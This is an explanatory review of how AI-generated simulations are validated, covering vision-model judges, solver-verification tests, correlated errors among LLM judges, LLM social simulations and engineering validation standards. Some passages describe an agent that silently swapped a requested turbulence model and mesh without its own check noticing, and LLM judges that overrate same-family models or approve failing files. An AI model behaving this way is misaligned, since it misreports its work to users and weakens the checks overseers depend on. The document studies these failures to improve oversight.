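When a request lacks the full specification that OceanCoder's verifier needs, a person who knows what the user expects has to judge the simulation. A model that can read the request and look at the results might be able to do this instead.

### Eight frames of an animation

*Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into an animated simulation. Its validator judges the pictures instead of the code. The system runs the generated code, captures eight evenly spaced frames and gives them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of criteria written for that request, such as whether a wave moves smoothly from left to right. Claude marks each criterion as pass, fail or uncertain.

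The system uses these marks to calculate an accuracy score. If the score is below 85 per cent, a smaller model attributes the fault to either the technical requirements or the code, and the system tries again. It makes up to ten attempts and returns the best one even if none reaches the threshold.

The tests covered classical mechanics, fluid dynamics, thermodynamics, electromagnetism, waves, reaction–diffusion (chemicals that react as they spread) and one domain without physics, data visualisation. The average score across seven scenarios was 91 per cent, and six of the seven (86 per cent) reached the threshold. But the validator produced these scores, so they show only that the system can pass its own validator. The baseline is also weak, because it is GPT-4's success rate of about 40 per cent on different problems, measured by other researchers in 2023.

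Four side-by-side comparisons are more informative. Without the validator, the model got three wrong. A fluid flowed without the expected vortices, an electromagnetic wave broke up into a checkerboard of numerical noise, and a heat simulation computed the steady state when it should have shown heat spreading over time. The heat simulation looked plausible and was a clear case of semantic misalignment. Shende and Camburn judged all four animations from the full system to be correct.

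The validator also made mistakes. It marked down a correct reaction–diffusion simulation because one criterion required energy to be conserved, which is not true of such a system. It also labeled a slow mixing process "static" because the frames looked similar.

### What frames leave out

A picture of the steel rod with the insulated end would be the same colour throughout, and a judge that knew about the cold plate should notice. No judge could detect the rod with the wrong conductivity from the temperature field alone.

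Frames can also miss motion. If the eight frames span a ten-second animation from start to end, they are $10/7\approx1.43$ seconds apart, so an object that swings 0.7 times a second is in the same place in every frame. Shende and Camburn's system rescales oscillations to between 0.1 and 5 per second so that viewers can see them, but most of that range is too fast for eight frames to follow. Rescaling may also change the numbers given in the request, so the animation can illustrate a phenomenon but can't be used to measure it.

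Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision judges on a larger scale in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, and say they are not aiming for numerical precision. Four vision models agreed with human labels on 83 to 88 per cent of about 2,100 videos, while two people agreed with each other on 87 per cent. However, the best judge passed only about 27 per cent of the playable videos. If people passed a similar share, a judge that rejected everything would agree with them about 73 per cent of the time. Another judge, which read only the code, tended to approve programs whose videos were wrong.

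*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision model 20 frames and separately uses the recorded motion to check rules such as conservation of mass. It uses both because the vision model can miss what happens between frames, and no finite list of rules covers everything that could go wrong.

### A gate that also rejected the good runs

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision check for an agent that plans fluid-flow studies, runs them in OpenFOAM and drafts a paper about them. After each run, the agent chooses which quantities to plot and draws the figures. A vision model first checks that the figures are readable, then checks whether they show the expected features and match the requirement for that run.

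In one study, the agent compared four turbulence models for flow over a downward step. The flow separates from the floor at the step and rejoins it downstream, and one quantity of interest was the distance between these two points. The agent's script gave a slightly negative distance for all four models, which would mean the flow rejoined the floor upstream of the step. The vision check flagged the problem, and the agent declined to rank the models. Two other agents reported distances between 6.55 and 7.84 step heights. A rule requiring a positive distance would also have caught this error, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

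The same study departed from the request in two other ways. The request included a Reynolds-stress model, a more elaborate kind of turbulence model, but the agent instead ran a second version of a simpler model. The request also required the same mesh for all four models, but the meshes had between 26,960 and 38,068 cells. Neither change appears in the vision check's verdicts on the four runs. The check compares figures with a requirement the agent writes for each run, so it cannot detect a change already in that requirement.

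To measure the check's reliability, Somasekharan and colleagues took four finished simulations and planted four kinds of failure in copies of each. They also included the four originals as controls:

| Condition | Flagged by the check |
|---|---|
| A requested output is missing | 4 of 4 |
| The requirement states a value the flow cannot reach | 4 of 4 |
| Output files contain zeros or other useless values | 4 of 4 |
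| The run stopped before the flow had settled | 2 of 4 |
| No planted failure | 4 of 4 |

The paper's main result is that the check caught 14 of the 16 planted failures, but rejecting every simulation would have caught all 16. It would also have made 80 per cent of the rejections correct, compared with 78 per cent for the check. Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to requirements for the controls that mentioned outputs missing from the test's figures. That explanation is reasonable, but missing outputs could also have helped the check catch some of the planted failures.

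The two unsettled runs passed because the stated end time had been shortened to match, so the plots looked complete. Calculating whether the flow was still changing would be a better test. On real runs that had passed the earlier checks, the vision check caught 7 of 21 silent failures.

### A high score with a requirement missing

AutoCred scores a simulation's credibility from plots of its output. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization*, built it on ChatGPT-5.1. The model turns a written description into a structured account of the expected behaviour, then into weighted indicators. It writes a plotting script, describes what the plots show, scores each indicator and checks the scores for consistency. The result for one run is

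$$A=\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of indicator $k$ and $s_k$ its score, and AutoCred averages this over all runs.

AutoCred separates good simulations from obviously bad ones. A model of wolves and sheep scored about 94 to 95 per cent when both populations survived, and 9 to 11 per cent with settings that made the wolves die out early. On 50 snapshots of simulated swarms, AutoCred's judgements were much closer to human labels than random guesses.

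A test with a financial model was harder. In real markets, a fall in prices often raises later volatility more than an equal rise does, which is known as the leverage effect. The GARCH(1,1) model cannot reproduce this, because it calculates volatility from the square of each price shock, and squaring removes the sign. Shrikant and colleagues added the leverage effect to the requirements and scored the model's output:

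| Simulation and requirement | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| GARCH, no leverage effect required | 96–98% |
| Constant volatility | 21–22% |
| GARCH, leverage effect required, model not named | 84–87% |
| GARCH, leverage effect required, model named as symmetric | 91–93% |

A user who needed the leverage effect would therefore have received a simulation that lacked it but still scored at least 84 per cent. The score is probably this high partly because it is an average. If the missing effect has a weight of 12 per cent and scores zero while everything else scores 97, the total is still 85.

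Naming the model raised the score, apparently because AutoCred then treated the missing effect as a known property of GARCH. Shrikant and colleagues consider this correct, since the simulation behaved as its description said it would. But a user who needs the effect has chosen the wrong model, and explaining why the model lacks it does not make the result usable.

### Telling valid solvers from invalid ones

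The vision checks were tested on small samples, and their errors mix poor figures with poor judgement. Berman and colleagues, whose Gemini models explained defects in textbook solvers, ran a more controlled test. They collected 32 short Python programs, eight for each of four equations:

| Equation | Form | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | $\partial_t u=\alpha\nabla^2u$ | Heat spreading through a material |
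| Wave | $\partial_t^2u=c^2\nabla^2u$ | Vibrations and travelling waves |
| Burgers | $\partial_t u+u\,\partial_x u=\nu\,\partial_x^2u$ | A simplified fluid that can form shocks |
| Navier–Stokes | $\partial_t\mathbf u+(\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u=-\nabla p/\rho+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf u$ | The flow of a viscous fluid |

Each program had an invalid counterpart that still ran but contained a defect, such as a reversed sign or an extra term. Every program had four versions: with its original comments, with no comments, with comments from a solver for a different equation, and with meaningless variable names. This gave 256 programs in total.

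Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analysing saved output, before giving a final answer. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 was right 93 per cent of the time from reading alone, and running the code raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning turned off started from a lower accuracy and gained 9.3 points from running the code.

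The newer model was also better in other ways at the higher reasoning settings:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid program scored above its valid twin, after running the code | 6% | At or near 0% |
| Explanation of a defect made a false claim about the code | 21% | 3.2% |
| Average number of actions | 4.24 | 2.42 |

Misleading comments hardly affected Gemini 3.7. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 accepted only a quarter of the valid programs that had misleading comments, even after running them.

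Progress was less even in a second experiment with eight open models. Each model was given a program, an equation, a verbal description and a table of output, and had to determine whether all four described the same system. The models reported a mismatch in 47 per cent of cases where all four matched, and in 63 per cent of cases where the program was wrong. Successive Qwen models got better at identifying the faulty item once they had detected a mismatch, but their false-alarm rate did not fall. A stronger judge may therefore still flag as many correct simulations, even if it is better at finding faults.

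These experiments also did not include a user's request. The Gemini test was about whether the program correctly solved its equation, so the accuracy of about 95 per cent, though impressive, is closer to a measure of verification than of whether the simulation answers a user's question.

### Matching values and misplaced blame

Gemini 3.7, at its higher reasoning setting, accepted a wave solver with a spurious forcing term, an extra push that violated conservation laws. The agent called the solver valid after finding that saved values matched the values it expected within a tolerance. Berman and colleagues point out that the agent was testing behaviour the faulty program had already produced.

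A simple example shows how a check like this can pass. Take a string of length 1 with fixed ends and a wave speed of 1, released from the shape $\sin(\pi x)$. If the spurious force has the same shape as the string and strength $g$, only the height $a(t)$ changes:

$$\frac{d^2a}{dt^2}=-\pi^2a+g.$$

Without the force, $a=\cos(\pi t)$, and with $g=\pi^2/2$, $a=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(\pi t)$. Both strings start at height 1 and return to it at $t=2$, so the faulty string exactly passes a test of its period or of its height at $t=2$. But the energy is proportional to $(da/dt)^2+\pi^2a^2$, which stays constant for the correct string and falls to zero at $t=1$ for the faulty one. The faulty string is then flat and motionless, which cannot happen to a freely vibrating string. An energy check would reveal the force, and so would a picture taken at $t=1$.

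With reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 made the opposite kind of mistake on a Burgers solver, reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. The solver divides the fluid into cells, and the content of each cell should change according to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{f_{\text{left}}-f_{\text{right}}}{\Delta x},$$

where $f_{\text{left}}$ and $f_{\text{right}}$ are the flows through the cell's two edges and $\Delta x$ is its width. The invalid program subtracted them in the wrong order, so a cell lost material when more was flowing in than out. The values soon stopped being numbers at all. Gemini 2.5 saw this and rejected the program, but it blamed the formula for the speed of the shock, which was correct.

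The rejection is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to trust the result. But an agent that followed the explanation would rewrite a correct formula and leave the reversed sign in place. Gemini 3.7 found the reversed sign by reading the code, then ran the program to see when the values blew up.

### When the judge shares the misreading

In Shende and Camburn's system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interprets the request, writes the criteria and the code, and judges the frames. If it misread the request, as in the example of the rod's cold plate, its criteria, code and verdict could all share the mistake.

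A separate judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the writer and the judge each misread 10 per cent of requests. If their errors are independent, both misread the same request 1 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q),$$

with $q=0.1$. For $\rho=0.56$ this is 6 per cent, so more than half of the writer's misreadings would meet a judge that had also misread the request.

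That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, the three together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Nobody has measured this correlation for misread simulation requests, so the 6 per cent is only an illustration.

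Shared errors also inflate some models' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. In *WorldSolver*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and also the top-scoring model, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5. The visual score counts for half of the total, so the lead could be explained if GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own working simulations about five points too high.

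Replacing the judge with a very different model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge, and using each vendor's more expensive version did not remove them. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that frontier models and small open models shared few errors, but a mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models because the small models made more mistakes.

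It should help more if the judge reads the user's original words and writes its criteria before it sees the agent's specification, code or explanation. This would also protect it from persuasive defences, such as the one Claude gave for its wrong graphene models. It would not help if the judge misread the user's words in the same way as the agent.

### How much agreement would be enough

These judges are inexpensive and quick to run. Shende and Camburn's vision check costs about two cents per animation, and Somasekharan and colleagues' check took 77 seconds per case in the planted-failure test. A model can also work from an informal requirement. AutoCred could determine whether wolves and sheep coexisted without a numerical definition of coexistence, whereas OceanCoder's verifier needed a precise rule even for when a payload touches the seabed. A judge that often detects an empty plot or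 a missing vortex is worth running on almost every simulation, as long as users don't treat its approval as proof. MOOSEnger's judge approved two files that did not run successfully.

Relying on approval requires much better evidence. Let $\pi$ be the share of finished simulations that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of accepted simulations that are wrong is then

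$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

In the MOOSE tests, about half of the files that ran contained a violation, so this example uses $\pi=0.5$. Somasekharan and colleagues' check caught a third of the wrong simulations on real runs. If a judge did the same here and never rejected a right simulation, 40 per cent of the simulations it accepted would still be wrong. To bring this down to 5 per cent while rejecting a tenth of the right ones, a judge would have to catch about 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least that share would require testing it on at least 59 independent silent failures, and with only 59 it would have to catch them all.

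A single agreement figure can't replace these two error rates. *SimuVerity* (2026) compared an evaluator of Simulink models, which engineers use to simulate control systems, with two experts who had not seen its scores. Over 30 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the experts' average, higher than the 0.87 between the two experts. This is strong evidence that the evaluator can rank models, but an evaluator that scored every model 20 points too high would rank them equally well and could still approve unusable ones.

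Experts may also disagree too much to set a clear standard. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the experts' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark's chosen judge scored 0.54 against the experts' majority verdict, while two other judges scored 0.43 and 0.34. Testing judges on planted failures avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answer, but the failures would have to include mistakes that leave the pictures unchanged, such as the rod's tenfold error in conductivity.

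## Simulated societies, where there is little ground truth

Researchers use language models to play voters, shoppers and social media users, hoping to learn what real people would do. If they simulate how voters would react to a new tax, for example, they usually have no correct answer to compare the result with, because nobody has tried the tax. By contrast, a tester who plants a failure in a flow simulation knows what the correct flow looks like.

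### Building a society out of personas

Each simulated person, or agent, starts with a persona, a description that might include age, education and personality. Researchers write the personas by hand, have a language model write them, or take them from survey data. As Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, many agents also have a memory of earlier events and a planning component. In each round, an agent sees some information, such as a message or a price, and the language model writes what the agent says or does. The program then updates the simulated world. Simpler studies leave out the interaction and have each persona answer a survey.

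Users need different things from a simulated society. A game designer may need only agents that behave plausibly. A market researcher needs the right share of agents to prefer each product. A government that wants to know whether a policy will work needs the simulation to predict the policy's effect correctly.

### Believable people and a missing effect

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which people decide whether to cooperate. At first, 25 per cent of them believe that cooperation will benefit them, and an intervention raises this share to 75 per cent. Real people in the example cooperate only if they believe this. The simulated people hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, because training has made the language model too obliging.

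| | Without intervention | With intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe cooperation pays (real and simulated) | 25% | 75% | +50 points |
| Real people who cooperate | 25% | 75% | +50 points |
| Simulated people who cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each simulated person is believable on their own, since some real people cooperate without expecting to gain from it. But the simulation makes a powerful intervention look useless.

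Comparing the overall rate of cooperation with real data would expose this mistake, but a comparison of averages would not reveal the one in the second example. There, two people each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first person always repeats their choice. The second person also repeats their own choice if they can't see the first person's, so the two match half the time. When the second person can see the first person's choice, a real person copies it and always matches, while a simulated person chooses the opposite and never matches. Everyone still chooses 1 half the time in every round, so the averages are identical, even though showing the choice raises matching by 50 percentage points among real people and lowers it by 50 in the simulation.

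Zheng and colleagues also tested eight recent models on 30 classic social science experiments. Each model predicted the direction of each experiment's effect from a description, and separately played all the participants. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 when predicting but 0.45 when simulating, and the others scored between 0.14 and 0.31 when simulating. Some of the gap may come from memorization, because a model trained on text about a famous experiment can reproduce its result when asked.

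In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found a similar problem with real data. Three small, older LLMs answered as the 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested climate messages in 62 countries. Their errors on individual answers were only 7 per cent larger than those of simple regression models, but their errors on the effects of the messages were 2.1 times as large.

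Making individual answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar respondents, the individual answers became more accurate, but Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. One likely cause is that the models tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the simulated answers.

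### How 35 studies checked their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched the Scopus database in March 2025 and found 209 papers, then looked for more in the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept studies in which several language-model agents interacted and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour. That left 35. They classified each study's methods of validation as follows:

| Basis for validation | Main method | Supporting method |
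|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Data from real people | 12 | 4 |
| Other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The middle column adds up to more than 35 because some studies had more than one main validation method. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 studies, and 15 of the 35 had no other kind. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes the 22 as relying on believability. That is a little harsh, since Larooij and Törnberg also count loose comparisons with known patterns as subjective. In one study that made such a comparison, agents stayed at home during a simulated epidemic, much as people did during COVID-19.

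Data from real people don't help much to validate a simulation if they don't concern what it is meant to show. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation of how a social media algorithm affects its users. Checking what users share and whom they follow would be relevant, but showing that their posts sound human provides little support. Most of the studies also reported only one run, although a language model can respond differently each time.

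Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may have made validation harder. Traditional social simulations have simple rules that a researcher can inspect, and statistical models have a firm basis in data, but simulations that use language models generally have neither. Larooij and Törnberg do see progress, since roughly half the studies they reviewed made some objective comparison with outside evidence. One person classified all the studies, and the search is now more than a year and a half old. But Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they reviewed 21 studies for *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Most of those studies compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents differed from each other as much as people do.

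Too little variety among simulated people can change the outcome even when their average is right. Wu and colleagues cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If a simulation gives everyone the average threshold of 49.5, nobody joins.

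### Consistent agents in an incomplete world

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that a social simulation built from AI agents can be "internally consistent" yet "externally misleading". Developers mostly train and test agents to stay in character and write coherent text, but a researcher comparing two policies needs the results to change when the policy changes and to stay the same when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt does. An agent can explain its decision convincingly while following a rule that no real person in that role would use.

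Their other argument concerns everything outside the agents. Social media users respond to each other, but a ranking algorithm determines which posts they see. Voting rules, prices and law enforcement also shape what people do. Suppose a platform wants to know what would happen if it showed a false story to fewer users. If the simulation has no ranking algorithm, the researcher can only describe the change to the agents in a prompt, and the result depends on how the model interprets it. This resembles a MOOSE file with a missing term, except that there is no standard set of equations to check the simulation against.

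Li and Tao offer no new experiment, but *Bias Cascade* supports their first argument. A market research study also shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing the human ones.

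### Surveys, events and experiments as references

Agreement with a survey would show that a model can reproduce how opinions were distributed at the time, but not how those opinions would change in response to a new policy. The model may also have been trained on the published results, in which case it could reproduce a 60–40 split without representing any of the people surveyed.

Models often fail this test anyway. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. For particular groups, such as people with low incomes, the models' answers were less accurate than the survey's overall average answer. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. In *When Synthetic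 Users Fail* (2026), a lookup by demographic group correctly predicted 59 per cent of individual answers to one large survey, and no language model did better.

Using new questions reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used questions that were new to a survey in 2026, although ten of them had appeared in 2024. The simulated and real distributions differed for most questions, but the rankings were informative. The model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about one topic, but the real figure was 56 per cent.

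Researchers can also hold back a historical event and see whether the simulation reproduces it from earlier conditions. One success is weak evidence, because a simulation that chose between two candidates at random would pick the winner half the time. The bigger problem is that the outcome may already be in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and dates may not help, because a model can often identify the event from the rest of the prompt.

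An event that happened after the model's training data ended is a safer test. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tests models on votes in the 2016 US and 2017 German elections, which may be covered in their training data, and adds the 2025 German election because most of the models' training data predated it. A newer model's training data may include that result too, so researchers have to keep finding new events.

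The most relevant reference for predicting an intervention's effect is an experiment that measured such an effect. Agreement would show that the simulated people responded to that intervention as real people did. Using the simulation for a different intervention still requires assuming that the agreement will carry over. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate" and classes it as heuristic.

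The best results of this kind are encouraging. Steve Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, describes a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that covered 70 US survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4's simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for experiments that were not public when its training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the correlation. But the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could reasonably use such a simulation to choose which of two messages to test first, but not to decide whether the better one is worth paying for.

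When a result is famous, it is harder to rule out that the model is recalling it. In the naming game, pairs of players each choose a word and earn a reward if they match. After enough rounds, the whole population usually settles on one word without anyone organising it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that language-model agents also do this spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the rules to 14 models and tested whether they recognised the game. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the word as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The agents could therefore have produced the same result by drawing on descriptions of the game in their training data.

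*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, by the original researchers (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), says that this concern does not rule out studying genuinely emergent behaviour. That seems right for some questions. Knowing that a convention will form does not tell an agent which word the others will choose, so the choice must come from the interaction or from the model's own preferences. But the fact that a convention forms is only weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

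Information about a result doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it, either. When Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 background material about the classic studies, its simulation score did not improve.

### Simulations that explore a mechanism

Wu and colleagues argue that social simulation should mainly explain patterns and suggest hypotheses rather than predict. They point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which represents no particular city but shows how simple preferences about neighbours can divide a population. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats simulated interventions as a source of hypotheses and a way to try out ideas before a field experiment. Larooij and Törnberg also think early, exploratory work may be the best use for these simulations.

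This is a reasonable defence for explorers, who don't need the simulation to forecast what a real population will do. But the mechanism they describe must still be the one that produces the pattern in the simulation.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), explain why this is difficult, using the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

$$f(t)=[p+q\,F(t)]\,[1-F(t)].$$

Here $F$ is the share of people who already have the product, $f$ the share who adopt it in the current year, $p$ the influence of advertising and $q$ the influence of other people. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.15$, 4.25 per cent of the population adopts the product in the year when half already have it. Setting $q$ to zero reduces this to 0.5 per cent, so one can calculate exactly how much other people's influence matters in the model.

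A version with language-model agents has no parameter $q$ to set to zero. The agents talk about the product, and one short conversation may have to represent a year of contact. If the researcher adds a rule that everyone must adopt the product after seeing six advertisements, the result is clear, but the conversations no longer affect it.

The researcher can still test the mechanism by preventing the agents from communicating. If adoption follows the same curve, conversation did not cause it, and the model may be reproducing the way new products usually spread. The pattern should also survive changes unrelated to the mechanism. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, rewording the agents' general instructions moved GLM-5.3's score from 0.45 to as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.59. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for systematic checks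 of this kind.

Such checks need many runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, or $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. That comes to $5,000 with the cheaper model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1, although they give the GPT-4.1 total as half a million dollars.

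## What the cases share, and what validation after the run has to include

Every simulation in this table ran, and each passed a check that somebody could have mistaken for proof of a correct result:

| Case | Where the error entered | What it passed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robots | The specification, which changed the operator's priority rule | Format checks, and zero deviation from the simulated rule | Rereading the original request |
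| Oil reservoir | A default that nobody discussed | Mass conservation and convergence | A second agent rebuilding the model from its report |
| MOOSE problems | Wrong or missing terms and boundary conditions | Running, and often converging | Comparing the equations with an expert's file |
| Flow benchmark | Not identified | Completion and numerical soundness | A reference simulation |
| Graphene reactor | The reaction equations | Convergence, mass balance and coverage bounds | Checking the equations and code term by term |
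| Lithium diffusivity | The analysis script | A sound trajectory | Reading the script |
| Payload lowered to the seabed | The line properties | Running and exporting every file | Comparing the saved model with the task, and the contact time with a reference |
| Moored vessel | The extraction of a force | Every input check | Checking the reported force |
| Flow over a step | The script that measured a distance | Running to the end | A vision model that compared the results with the requirement |
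| Climate messages | Probably the link between beliefs and actions | Fairly accurate individual answers | The effects measured in the real experiment |

In eight of these ten cases, rereading the request, reading the script or comparing the model with what the user had asked for was enough to find the problem, even without knowing the right answer. Only the flow benchmark and the climate study required a result obtained in some other way. But the table contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it may make such errors look easier to find than they are.

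### What made the errors easy or hard to find

Software could check only the requirements that someone had written down. A program could check the payload's lines against the task, but it could not check the hospital's priority rule, because the specification no longer contained it, or the reservoir's fluids, because the request did not include compressibility.

A reference result can catch errors that nobody thought to look for, but it rarely shows where they are. Yin and colleagues found 51 flow simulations that were sound but gave wrong values for the requested metrics, and the comparison alone does not show which setting was wrong in each. Song and colleagues' comparison of equations identifies the wrong term, but not how far off the temperature will be.

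Errors in the output usually take less work to correct than errors in the model. The moored vessel's saved results were sound, so the engineer would only need to extract the force again. The payload's lines had the wrong stiffness, so every result from that model was suspect and the engineer would have to rerun the simulation.

### Listing the requirements before the run

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, says that modelers should specify a model's purpose, the performance it must reach and the context of its use before validation begins. He says the most common problem with ecological and environmental models is that modelers fail to state the validation criteria.

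Suppose an engineer wants the drag coefficient of a car,

$$C_D=\frac{F}{\tfrac12\rho U^2A},$$

where $F$ is the drag force, $\rho$ the density of the air, $U$ its speed and $A$ the car's frontal area. The list might begin like this:

| Item | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Air speed | 30 m/s | Stated in the request |
| Frontal area | 2.2 m² | Stated in the request |
| Air density | 1.2 kg/m³ | Derived from the stated temperature and pressure |
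| Turbulence model | Any standard one | Default that the user permits |
| Road | Still, or moving with the air | Unresolved |
| Drag coefficient | Average over the settled flow, within 5 per cent | Stated in the request |

EasyFoam sorts its decisions into the same four kinds: stated, derived, default and unresolved. Here it would have to settle the question about the road before starting the run.

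Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation* that people often state a purpose ambiguously. An evaluator therefore first has to establish what would count as success. Two designers might both ask for a car's drag, one to estimate fuel use and the other to find out which part of the body causes it. A correct total is enough to estimate fuel use, but finding the cause also requires correct pressures on each part.

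Fixing the criteria in advance, as the graphene researcher did, makes it harder to choose a tolerance that the result happens to meet. It also helps to confirm that the simulation will save the data the checks need. After one of EasyFoam's skill revisions, the agent read the required outputs from a short trial run of a shallow-water problem before starting the full simulation.

### Inspecting the model and testing known answers

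The next step is to compare the built model with the list, item by item. The saved model is the best one to inspect because it also records the defaults. Whoever makes the comparison also needs the original request, in case the list is wrong. The outputs need a separate check, as with the offshore programs. For the car, this means recalculating the drag coefficient from the saved force.

As in the flow benchmark, an item without evidence should not count as a pass. Automated verdicts also need some checking. Ko and Lin reviewed 28 tests of their hospital system by hand and found that 4 of the 18 their script had passed should have failed. The script had also failed 3 correct responses.

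Inspection doesn't replace running the model, because a file can match the requested physics and still fail to run, as two did in *MOOSEnger* (2026).

The user can work out some answers without a simulation. If the car is symmetrical and faces straight into the wind, the average side force should be zero. Doubling the air speed should roughly quadruple the drag force. The reactor with its reaction switched off and the single lithium ion were tests of this kind, and a manufactured solution can provide such a test for many equations.

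Such a test is useful only if the suspected mistake would make it fail. Both car tests would pass even if the final script used the wrong frontal area, since neither involves that area. Measuring the car's frontal area from the mesh and comparing it with the value in the script would catch the mistake.

### Comparing the result with a measurement

*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the comparison with measurements after verification and after estimating the uncertainty of both the simulation and the measurements. ASME's V&V 20 standard covers such comparisons in fluid dynamics and heat transfer.

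Say the simulated drag coefficient is $S=0.330$ and a wind tunnel gives $D=0.300$. The comparison error is

$$E=S-D=0.330-0.300=0.030.$$

This difference combines several errors:

$$E=\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{num}}+\delta_{\text{input}}-\delta_D.$$

The model error $\delta_{\text{model}}$ comes from the model's assumptions, such as its treatment of turbulence. The numerical error $\delta_{\text{num}}$ comes from the mesh and the iterations, $\delta_{\text{input}}$ from inexact input values, and $\delta_D$ from the measurement. The measurement error has a minus sign because $D$ is subtracted.

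Nobody knows these errors exactly, but an engineer can estimate the typical size of the last three, known as their standard uncertainties. A mesh study gives the numerical uncertainty, here 0.005. Varying the inputs within their plausible ranges gives 0.010, and an analysis of the wind-tunnel experiment gives 0.008. If the errors are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{0.005^2+0.010^2+0.008^2}\approx0.0137.$$

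The model error probably lies between $E-k\,u_{\text{val}}$ and $E+k\,u_{\text{val}}$, where $k$ depends on how confident the user wants to be. For normally distributed errors, $k=2$ gives about 95 per cent confidence. The interval for the car is then about 0.003 to 0.057.

The tolerance has to come from the user. An engineer who needs 5 per cent accuracy allows an error of $0.05\times0.300=0.015$. The observed difference is twice that, so the result fails. Someone who needs only 20 per cent accuracy allows 0.060. The whole interval is within that limit, so the same simulation passes.

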